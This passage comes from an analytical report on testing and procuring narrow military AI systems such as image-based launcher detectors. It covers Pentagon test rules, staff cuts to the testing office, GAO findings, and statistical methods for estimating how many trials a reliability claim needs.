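Of the cases here, only Evolv's involves a regulator's accusation that a seller promised more than it could support. The Air Force's experimental target recognition program was a prototype that did badly in a test, reporting 90% confidence while being right about 25% of the time, and a general described the failure in public. Maven's first algorithms in Somalia also look like an ordinary early failure. The head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center was more forthcoming than most sellers, volunteering that automatic targeting captures less than half of its targets. In the case of FEMA's damage model, officials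 knew about a weakness and did not tell later users.

Programmes can also overstate a technology's maturity by setting too short a schedule. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 weapons programmes entered a fast-track route, meant to take no more than five years, with immature technologies. Most of these were not AI projects. Programmes can reasonably work on immature technology, but it is a mistake to promise it on a timetable that suits something nearly finished.

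### The case for buying early

Waiting for complete evidence can also do harm. GAO found that the Pentagon's major weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A detector that took that long would have been trained on images from an earlier war. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative.

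Some faults also appear only in use. For example, Maven's weakness in snow became clear in Ukraine, and the vendors then retrained the models on new images. No laboratory testing could have fully prepared the system for that war, and refusing to field it until it had passed every test might have delayed both its deployment and the discovery of this weakness.

GAO recommends a version of this approach, in which programmes quickly deliver a limited first product and improve it in repeated rounds, but it wants the technology in that first product to be mature. Nine programmes that entered the fast-track route with several immature technologies have made limited progress in maturing them, and some programmes have ended without producing anything that troops could use. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to require mature technology at the start or develop immature technology separately.

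A narrow AI system's maturity depends on the conditions, so the same detector may be mature over desert and experimental over snow. A unit could reasonably buy it for the desert now and try it in snow with analysts checking every detection. This approach suits a tool that sorts images much better than a munition that attacks what the software flags. Learning from use also requires someone to record the errors, which FEMA's officials did not do.

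### A clause that keeps the conditions

A contract can allow an early purchase and still state what the evidence covers. A clause for the launcher detector might read:

> The system must detect the missile launchers listed in Annex A by day, over snow-covered farmland, from 500 to 1,500 metres, in video from the buyer's own drone camera. An independent tester appointed by the buyer must collect the test video, and the contractor must not see it before the test. The video must include at least 200 separate encounters with launchers and 2,000 with other vehicles, and repeated frames of one vehicle count as one encounter. The contractor must fix one alarm threshold before the test. At that threshold, the system must find at least 80% of launchers and flag at most 2% of other vehicles, and the tester must establish each figure with a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The result applies only to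 the tested version and the conditions in the first sentence, and the contractor must state this restriction wherever it cites the result. The buyer must repeat the test after any retraining and record every failed test. The buyer may keep, reuse and share the video, the system's outputs and the results. If the system fails, the contractor may correct it and take one further test on new video. If it fails again, the buyer may end the contract without making the final payment.

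Because of the 95% confidence requirement, a raw score of 80% is not enough to pass. The detector must find at least 170 of the 200 launchers, or 85%, and flag no more than 29 of the 2,000 other vehicles. A detector whose true recall is exactly 80% would meet the recall requirement less than 5% of the time, while one whose true recall is 90% would do so about 99% of the time. These figures assume the encounters are independent. Two hundred passes over the same five launchers would be much weaker evidence, so the tester should vary the vehicles and sites as well as the flights.

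Fixing one threshold prevents the contractor from reporting detections at a sensitive setting and false alarms at a strict one. The limit on false alarms is a share of the vehicles that aren't launchers, so adding launchers to the test video can't loosen it as it could in the earlier example. The model has to be retested after retraining because two versions can score the same on familiar images and behave differently in snow.

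Contractors may charge more under this clause to accept the risk of failing, and the buyer has to find launchers and snow for the test. An army rarely has access to an enemy's newest launcher, so the tester may need to use similar vehicles or replicas, which Annex A should identify as substitutes. For an urgent purchase, the buyer could accept a smaller test with a higher required score. With 50 launchers instead of 200, the detector would have to find 45, or 90%, to support the same claim. If even that takes too long, the buyer can state in the contract that performance in snow is unknown and pay to measure it during the first winter.

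## What do defence bodies require before fielding, and are the checks carried out?

A defence department can require a winter test from one supplier through a contract clause, or from every programme through its own rules. In the United States, the most detailed rules for testing narrow AI systems are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which the Pentagon's operational test office issued in December 2024. The manual covers many causes of failure in new conditions, including test data that too closely resembles the training data. About six months after issuing it, the office had lost two thirds of its civilian posts.

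### The independent test set

In the manual, the Department of Defense divides the data for a model into four sets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers | Teaching the model |
| Validation | Data from the same population as the training set | Developers | Checking progress and tuning |
| Test | Possibly data from that population again | Developers and testers | Measuring the finished model |
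| Independent test | New data, including OOD inputs | Testers only | Measuring operational performance |

The training, validation and test sets are standard laboratory practice. Developers and testers share the test set so that both measure the model in the same way. The independent test set is the most likely to expose a weakness in snow. It must have no items in common with the other sets, and testers must keep it from the developers. It must also represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those defence planners use, and mix familiar inputs with out-of-distribution (OOD) ones.

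With that mixture, a tester can measure the drop in performance between familiar and new conditions. But the manual doesn't require separate scores or state how many OOD inputs to include. If they make up 5% of the test set, a detector that gets 95% of the familiar images right and every unfamiliar one wrong will still score about 90% overall.

Basing the test set on planning scenarios also limits what it can reveal. Such a test would have exposed Maven's weakness in snow only if the planners had thought of a European winter.

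### What programmes must do and what they may do

Some of the manual's requirements are firm. Testers must evaluate the model as part of the complete system, together with the people who use it, and must examine the consequences of its errors. This includes considering whether compressing the model to run on different hardware, such as a drone's processor, has changed its behaviour.

The manual uses "may" for other checks, including testing the model by itself, tracking its performance under adversarial attack, and enlarging the independent test set over time. A programme could apparently follow the manual while using the same independent test set for years.

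Prioritising tests of the complete system makes sense because a commander needs analysts to find launchers and has little use for a model that scores well in isolation. But a tester can run a model on thousands of stored images in the time it takes to arrange one flight, so the optional tests of the model alone could cover the most kinds of weather and terrain for the money.

The manual is stricter about enemy action in live-fire testing, which examines whether a system can survive attack and, if it is a weapon, destroy its target. These tests must include attempts to deceive the model and poison its data. An imagery tool for analysts may never go through live-fire testing, so testing it against attacks on its model could remain optional.

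Test agencies must also define what counts as an adequate test. The manual's two example measures are how far the test data differs from the training data, and whether the test data contains the combinations of features that occur in the operating environment. A detector may cope with snow and with camouflage netting but fail when it meets both. Five flights are enough to include each of four kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and three altitude bands at least once, but these conditions make 60 combinations.

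The manual sets no minimum for either measure. A single minimum would hardly suit both a mine detector and an image-sorting tool, so it is sensible to let the agency choose, provided that somebody outside the programme reviews the choice. The operational test office does this for programmes on its oversight list, and also decides whether they may depart from the manual.

Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds". But the manual tells testers to identify and prioritise cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)", which, read literally, excludes cases beyond them. The requirement for OOD inputs suggests that the drafters didn't intend that exclusion, but testers short of time could follow the literal reading.

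Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do as it moves outside its expected limits, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour. The Air Force target recognition program that reported 90% confidence while giving mostly wrong answers would probably have done badly in this evaluation.

All of this requires access to the model and its data. A tester who has never seen the training data can't measure how far the test data differs from it. The manual therefore makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications, and for securing the data rights the testers need. It also tells test organisations to help shape contracts so that the government can obtain the trained model.

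### Systems outside the manual

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It therefore covers systems like Maven's vehicle detectors, but not the language model now used alongside them or a program like Falco, which learned to dogfight by trial and error. A drone might well combine a detector that the manual covers with a flight controller that it doesn't.

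The December 2024 text leaves these techniques out, which was more honest than pretending that procedures for vehicle detectors would work on them. It promises an update when test procedures for these techniques mature, but gives no date. The gap has become more important since the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with leading AI companies, whose main products are generative models.

The manual may also change in other ways. A January 2026 strategy instructed the Pentagon's AI office to align existing AI policy guidance with its directives, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A programme manager should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

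### Which documents bind

Manual 5000.101 is one of several documents on the subject, some more binding than others. Federal law takes precedence over the manual. It created the operational test office and requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full-rate production. The law covers weapons of all kinds and has no special rules on training data or out-of-distribution inputs.

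The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing to show that a weapon will work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Certain weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

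The directive requires testing against an adaptive enemy, which the Marines' trial of the person detector showed was needed. The directive applies to weapons, though, so it covers munitions that choose their own targets but generally not imagery tools that suggest targets to an analyst.

The Department of Defense's developmental-testing guidebook of February 2025 is advisory, so programmes can ignore it without breaking a rule. In it, the department tells test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models react to small changes in input and depend on their training data in complex ways, and partly because developers keep changing the system during testing. Together, these factors make it hard to generalise from any one test. The guidebook recommends involving testers early and supplementing physical tests with mathematical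 methods.

Like the manual, the guidebook leaves much of reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. It also excludes systems that rely only on rules written by people, on the grounds that ordinary software testing is enough for them. Patriot's classification software was such a system, so the guidebook doesn't cover every system that can fail in new conditions.

The department's principles for "responsible AI" carry less weight than a directive or manual. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, which encourage practices such as verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of them, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction", though officials understood the tenets to be important.

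| Document | Force | What it adds on unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Binding statute | Operational testing of major weapons |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy for autonomous weapons | Testing against an enemy who adapts |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding policy, with approved exceptions | Independent test set with OOD inputs |
| Developmental-testing guidebook | Advice | Methods for test teams |
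| Responsible AI memorandum | Expected practice | Encouragement to monitor systems in use |

The only document in the table that requires testing on OOD inputs is therefore a policy manual, which the Pentagon can change or set aside without congressional approval.

### Britain, NATO, Europe and China

Britain's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, starts from the conditions of use and gives less guidance on how to divide the data. Under its definition of the approved domain, a team with no results from snow shouldn't be able to include snow in that domain. This makes the consequence of not testing in snow clearer than the US manual does, though the manual gives more help in designing such a test. The directive is mandatory within the Ministry of Defence, but its rule of proportionate assurance leaves each team to judge how much evidence is enough.

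In 2021 NATO members agreed that AI applications should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout their lives. A NATO board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023, and the alliance's revised 2024 strategy called for shared testing arrangements. These steps could spare a small country the cost of building its own test centre, but the principles leave certification largely to national procedures, so each member still decides under its own rules what to field.

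The European Union's AI Act, which sets binding duties for high-risk civilian systems, exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A border camera and an army's drone detector could therefore use nearly the same model but be subject to very different legal requirements. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025, but it is only advice to member states.

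In 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, announced a pilot scheme that uses a standard evaluation to accredit AI models for analysing satellite and aerial images. Accrediting the model instead of each weapon programme could save many users from repeating tests. But an accredited vehicle detector would still be unproven in a region missing from the evaluation, so the certificate is useful only if it names the places and sensors the evaluation covered.

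Less is public about China. In a 2021 paper submitted to UN arms talks, its government called for human control over weapons and for safer, more reliable military AI. Rules on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, and state media said they bring trials closer to real combat. China does not appear to have published any document as specific about training and test data as Manual 5000.101. The published papers don't show whether China's armed forces have strict internal rules for learned systems or none at all.

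### The cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The department estimated that this would save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The redundancy argument had some basis, because the Army, Navy and Air Force run their own test teams. The central office sets policy and oversees their testing of major programmes.

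GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which appeared in June, lists the office's authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
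| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts describe a larger cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts it at nearly 100 civilian posts. A letter to Hegseth from members of the Senate and House armed services committees, released in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), reports a drop from 126 to 30. Both cite GAO, but the pre-order posts in GAO's table add up to 89.

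By January 2026 the office had regained a quarter of the posts it lost. Cyber assessment was almost back to its old size, but the land warfare team, which would probably oversee a vehicle detector for the Army, had five posts, down from 19.

The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes in the fiscal years from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so not all of the fall is a loss of oversight. The office decided that some others no longer needed oversight, and it is hard to know how much the staff shortage influenced those decisions.

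The number of programmes per civilian post is a rough measure of workload. It was about 3.0 before the order and 5.8 just after it, and had fallen to 3.8 by January 2026. It fell only because the list of programmes was shorter, as 265 programmes would have meant 5.9 for each of the 45 posts. Programmes differ greatly in size, and the ratio leaves out military staff and contractors.

The office's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They believed this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They may not be neutral, because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but they are best placed to know which test plans they no longer read closely. GAO shared their concern about reduced oversight and also found that the reorganisation had streamlined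 some processes. Its published summary does not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts, but only a year had passed and undocumented faults are hard to count.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, managed the office's test data under contract. When the reorganisation stopped that work, staff lost access to the data for about two months. Depending on one contractor is a particular weakness for AI testing, because an independent test set is useless while its owners can't open it. GAO suggested considering a repository run by the department itself. The office had also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

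Most weapons on the fast-track acquisition route are already outside this oversight. As of February 2026 there were about 110 such efforts, and the oversight office's list included 15 of them, according to GAO figures in a letter from Senator Warren's office. GAO reports that action officers feared the services could use the route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests, but it does not report seeing this happen. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

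Manual 5000.101 still applies to an AI system that isn't on the oversight list, whichever route the programme takes. The system's own service may still test it well, but no separate office would ask whether five flights were enough or whether anyone had considered snow.

### A board that can waive requirements

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth made speed the priority, set new timelines and told the department to judge AI by its effect on missions. GAO describes this as part of a "wartime footing". The emphasis on missions could improve testing, because a measured effect on a mission is better evidence than a benchmark score.

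The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements that are not set by statute. The board could in principle excuse a programme from having to withhold a test set or include OOD inputs, because those requirements come from a manual. It could not waive the legal duty to test a major weapon in realistic conditions. But a programme can meet that duty with a well-run trial in good weather, unless someone also requires testing in bad weather.

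A waiver may be reasonable, since a small team adapting an image-sorting tool might otherwise spend months on documents designed for a missile. The risk is lower if the board records what evidence is missing and restricts the system's use accordingly. For example, it could release the launcher detector without a winter test on condition that analysts check every detection it makes in snow.

### Ten AI projects under review

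GAO's October 2026 review is one of the few sources on how programmes follow the responsible AI tenets. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Department of Defense between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The survey predates the 2026 strategy, so its results don't reflect the strategy's effects.

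Four of the ten respondents reported that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output after fielding, according to EconoTimes. Six offices had identified operational risks and four had not. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. Still, if an office has identified no risks in a system that troops will use in combat, it is more likely that nobody has looked for them than that none exist.

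The answers about monitoring suggest that some projects may not have followed Manual 5000.101, which requires a monitoring plan, but they don't prove it. Some of the ten projects may use techniques that the manual excludes, and a respondent may not know about a plan a colleague wrote. The ten cases were also hand-picked from at least 378, so they can't be used to estimate compliance across the department.

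Every respondent had nevertheless taken at least one step towards the governance tenet, and nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to. The obstacles they reported were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) relays the Marine Corps's complaint that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force's that suppliers' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. The Air Force's complaint matters for the manual's measure of the difference between test and training data, because testers must see both to use it.

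The central division for responsible AI, which should help with such problems, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department reported problems during that period that meetings could have helped to solve. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning what others did while it built its own oversight system.

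By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The plan was meant to supply the tools and staff that good tests depend on. However, the number of unfinished tasks is a poor measure of safety because it gives a missing document the same weight as a missing test, which matters more.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter setting out its duties and meeting schedule, and address the shortage of staff. The department agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

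### The end of public test reports

For decades, the operational test office published an annual report on how major weapons performed in testing. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the department had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes this as the end of the public reports and notes that the department argues its cuts to the office will save money. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says it has put copies of the old reports and oversight lists online.

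The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth argue that the law requires an unclassified version. The passage they quote requires the office to send Congress one whenever the main report is classified or restricted. It is less clear that the department must also post that version online, although the members write that Congress intended public release.

Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who reads that a detector fails under a certain kind of netting will use that netting. But a report can leave out such details and still state whether a system met its requirements, how many tests it underwent, and whether they included conditions outside its training data. Taking down reports that the department had already cleared for release protects few secrets, since anyone who wanted them could have kept copies. It mainly makes the reports harder to find for the public and for small allies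 deciding whether to buy the same system.

### Is faster fielding worth the risk?

In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delivery times give his argument some support. GAO reports that major programmes now take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019. Many programmes attribute their delays to problems found in testing.

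A simple calculation shows when speed is worth it. Suppose a system brings a benefit G in each month that it works and does harm L in each month that it doesn't, and a further test would take a few months. If the probability that the system works in the coming conditions is p, fielding it at once is better than waiting when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L).

For a tool that sorts images, a failure might do a third as much harm as a success does good, mostly by wasting time. Fielding it early is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25%. For a munition whose mistakes do ten times as much harm as its successes do good, the chance of success has to be above 91%. Hegseth's argument is therefore much stronger for Maven's original job of helping analysts than for a weapon that picks its own targets.

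The calculation assumes that the army would discover a failure in use as quickly as in a test, which is doubtful if nobody is sure who is monitoring the system. It also requires an unbiased estimate of p, but a programme office that has spent years and a large budget on a detector has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

The main case for an independent tester is that the services' own testers, who may be just as skilled, work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed in tests. The congressional letter quotes GAO's finding that the office's senior civilian posts had put it on "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. The 2025 reorganisation abolished the deputy directors'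 posts at that level.

An independent office can also waste time by demanding tests that produce no useful information, or by joining a programme so late that any fault it finds is expensive to correct. But skipping the test wouldn't remove the fault. If a detector can't detect launchers in snow, the programme's staff will find out from either a tester or a unit in the field, and retraining the model is cheapest if they find out early.

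Earlier testing would help with both speed and safety. In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended involving testers from the start and testing in rapid, repeated rounds. It found that the Pentagon's policies for major and fast-track programmes largely did not reflect these practices. By August 2026 the department had carried out none of the report's 13 recommendations, according to the congressional letter.

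## How many tests would a claim of reliability need?

The contract clause for the launcher detector required 200 encounters to support a claim of 80% recall in one set of conditions. Stricter claims need more trials, and a claim that covers many conditions can need more trials than any test range could run.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a contractor says that a detector misses fewer than 1% of launchers. Each trial is one encounter with a launcher, and a miss counts as a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the detector gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials without a failure with probability

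(1 − p)^n.

A detector that misses 1% of launchers has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a miss, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Its chance of completing 299 trials without a miss is less than 5%. After 299 clean trials, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A limit of 10% requires about 30 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Engineers call such a series a "success run", and *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) reviews the method.

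Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as one age group. If only ten of a detector's 300 failure-free trials took place in snow, the upper limit on its failure rate in snow is 26%, not 1%.

A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A detector that misses 0.5% of launchers meets the 1% claim, but it would fail a 299-trial test 78% of the time. A tester can allow one failure by running 473 trials, or two by running 628. Most detectors miss far more than 1% of targets, so testers usually measure the failure rate instead of requiring zero failures. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within five points takes around 250 encounters. Either way, a claim about one set of conditions needs a few hundred independent trials.

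### Why frames are not trials

Video makes it easy to overstate the number of trials, because consecutive frames look almost the same and a detector that recognises a launcher in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. Suppose a flight produces 3,000 frames showing ten parked launchers, 300 frames of each, and the detector finds the launcher in every frame. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.1% only if the frames were independent.

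A standard correction divides the number of frames, N, by a factor that depends on the frames per launcher, m, and the correlation between results on two frames of one launcher, r:

effective number of trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With r = 0.9, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 11 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 24%. Even with r = 0.1, they are equivalent to only 97 trials. The tester has to estimate r from other tests, because a run without failures contains no variation to measure.

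The ten launchers aren't fully independent trials either. They shared one afternoon's light, haze and altitude, so a change in any of these could have made the detector miss several at once. Collecting 300 independent trials means varying the vehicles, sites and days.

### How conditions multiply

A commander wants a detector that works in all the conditions a unit may meet. Even a short list produces many combinations:

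| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Farmland, forest, town, desert | 4 |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Time of day | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Viewing angle | Overhead, steep, medium, shallow | 4 |
| Concealment | None, partial, full netting | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 576 combinations, and 300 trials of each would make 172,800 trials in total. A range that staged 40 separate encounters every day would need nearly 12 years to finish them. Most tests at US electronic warfare facilities last a few weeks and allow a couple of thousand runs, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). The centre is a group of universities that does research for the Pentagon.

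A tester could instead draw 300 encounters at random from all the conditions. If the detector failed in none of them, the result would support a claim that its average failure rate is under 1%. But if the 576 combinations were equally common, the sample would probably miss about 340 of them. The detector could also fail every time in five combinations and still have an average failure rate below 1%, and an enemy would need only one of those five to defeat it.

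Testers can drop combinations that are rare or impossible, such as snow in most deserts. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) did this for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and cut the number of combinations by 60%, to 76,416. The existing data contained 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. The low figure is unsurprising, because nobody had designed that data to cover the combinations, but it shows how few of them ordinary data can cover.

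### Designed experiments

A designed experiment changes several factors at once according to a plan, and a statistical model then separates their effects. One encounter over farmland, in snow and at dusk adds evidence about all three conditions. If the tester spreads 1,200 encounters evenly, less than 1% of the 172,800 trials, each kind of weather gets 300 and each time of day gets 400.

The reduction in tests depends on an assumption about how the effects of conditions combine. In a common model, each condition multiplies the odds of detection by a fixed factor. The tester then estimates 14 numbers (one baseline and 13 multipliers) instead of 576.

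Suppose the detector finds 95% of launchers in clear weather without netting, which is odds of 19 to 1. It finds 80% in snow (4 to 1) and 75% under netting (3 to 1). For netting in snow, the model predicts odds of

19 × (4/19) × (3/19) = 12/19,

or a recall of 39%. If snow settles on the netting and hides the launcher completely, the true figure may be close to zero.

Adding a term for every pair of conditions would let the model capture this, but estimating the resulting 81 numbers would take more trials. A precaution that needs fewer trials is to fit the model without a few of the combinations and then check its predictions against them. Computer experiments can use space-filling designs, which spread the runs across the whole range of conditions. The Department of Defense (2025) covers these designs in its guidebook on testing with modelling and simulation.

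### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing puts every pair of conditions, or every triple, in at least one test. A single test of the detector covers ten pairs, including snow with netting and snow with dusk, so the number of tests stays small.

| What the tests must cover | Number to cover | Minimum tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of conditions | 129 | 16 |
| Every triple | 460 | 64 |
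| Every set of four | 816 | 192 |
| Every full combination | 576 | 576 |

The method comes from software testing. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) cites earlier research that traced most software faults to interactions between two, three or four components. If a detector's failures follow the same pattern, 64 well-chosen tests will include most of the dangerous combinations.

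However, one test of a combination isn't enough for a detector. A fault in ordinary software usually causes a failure every time the conditions that trigger it occur. But a detector might miss only half the launchers under netting in snow, which gives it an even chance of passing a single test. With 300 trials in each test, covering every pair takes 4,800 trials and every triple 19,200. The 16 tests for pairs still leave out 560 full combinations and at least 300 of the 460 triples.

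The share of tests a detector passes also shouldn't be read as its reliability in service, because these tests include rare conditions about as often as common ones. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that test selections resembled the training data less as the required combinations grew from pairs to triples to sets of four. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) therefore checks separately whether the data reflect the operating conditions and whether they contain the required combinations. It runs the checks in that order because any data added to pass the first would change the result of the second.

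The guarantee depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If the tester merged terrain and weather into one factor called "scene", with 16 levels, covering every pair would take 64 tests instead of 16. Those tests would also cover more, since each pair that includes a scene would combine a terrain, a kind of weather and one other condition.

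### Using earlier results

Bayesian test planning starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, based on what testers already know, and updates it after each result. If testers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, they need 298 trials without a failure, one fewer than under the classical method, to reach a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

Counting earlier tests gives a larger reduction in new trials. If the detector passed 200 developmental trials without a failure and the planners count them in full, they need only 98 more. If they count each earlier trial as half a trial, they need 198 more. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML* (2023), an earlier report from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, describes Bayesian methods that combine results from contractors, developmental testing, live-fire testing, simulation and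 operational testing to get weapons to troops sooner.

It would be wasteful to ignore 200 successful trials run in the same conditions and with the same version of the model as the 98 new ones. But if the earlier trials took place in summer and the new ones in snow, the combined result supports "under 1%" only on the assumption that snow makes no difference. The snow trials alone support "under 3%". Planners should therefore decide how much weight to give earlier results before they see the new ones, and explain their choice.

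### Testing where failure matters most

Testers can also put more trials where failures are likely or costly. One standard formula gives each condition a share of the trials proportional to

w × c × √(p × (1 − p)),

where w is the condition's share of missions, c is the cost of a failure and p is the expected failure rate. Suppose 10% of missions take place in snow, where testers expect the detector to miss 40% of launchers, and each miss costs five times as much as elsewhere. On the other missions they expect it to miss 2%. Snow should then get about two thirds of the trials.

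The tester then has to reweight the results to match the mission's proportions. Otherwise, the detector would appear to miss about 27% of launchers, when it misses 5.8% over all missions.

To use this method, planners need a rough estimate of the failure rates before the test. If they wrongly consider a condition safe, they will give it few trials and may not notice the mistake. Adaptive designs reduce this risk by starting with a small test and adding trials where the errors or the variation are largest. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends them for electronic warfare systems that use AI, but says researchers still need to work out when to stop testing. A tester who stops as soon as the results look good will overstate the system's reliability.

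The centre also tried a method that chooses each test by weighing the uncertainty it removes against its cost. For a simulated self-driving car's vision system, 17 mostly cheap tests gave the same certainty as ten of the most realistic ones, at 37% of the cost. To use the method, planners must know how well the cheap tests predict real performance. This trial was also entirely in simulation.

### Does coverage predict failure?

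Testers can apply the same idea to the training data. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that a dataset contains. For combinations of t conditions,

coverage = (combinations of t conditions in the data) / (all possible combinations of t conditions).

If the detector's training data contain 110 of the 129 possible pairs, their coverage for t = 2 is 85%. Adding vehicle type as a factor can also reveal shortcuts. If every launcher in the data stands on gravel, the pair "launcher, grass" is missing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies because its training data lacked huskies in snow.

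Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a related measure, called set difference coverage, for comparing two datasets:

set difference = (combinations in the deployment data but not in the training data) / (combinations in the deployment data).

If a winter mission contains 60 pairs of conditions and the training data lack 15 of them, the set difference is 25%. Planners could estimate this figure from a map and a forecast before anyone collects an image.

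*Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) applied the measure to a model that recognised aircraft in images of Southern California. In Northern California the model was 93% accurate, below the desired 98%. Of the combinations in the northern images, 12% were missing from the southern ones, while only 2% of those in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports that a model trained in the north showed no drop in accuracy in the south. The measure correctly identified the harder direction, but with only two regions it had a 50% chance of doing so by luck.

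The team then added about 150 northern images with missing combinations to the training data. Accuracy rose to between 96 and 97%, compared with 95% after adding the same number of random images. However, the team also removed the chosen images from the test set. If the model had previously got all of them wrong, removing them would have raised accuracy by about 1.5 points even if it had learned nothing, which would explain most of the difference between the chosen and random images.

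Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a more detailed test on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four factors: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dark the image was, and which group of similar images it belonged to.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Combinations in test but not training | Combinations in training but not test |
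|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

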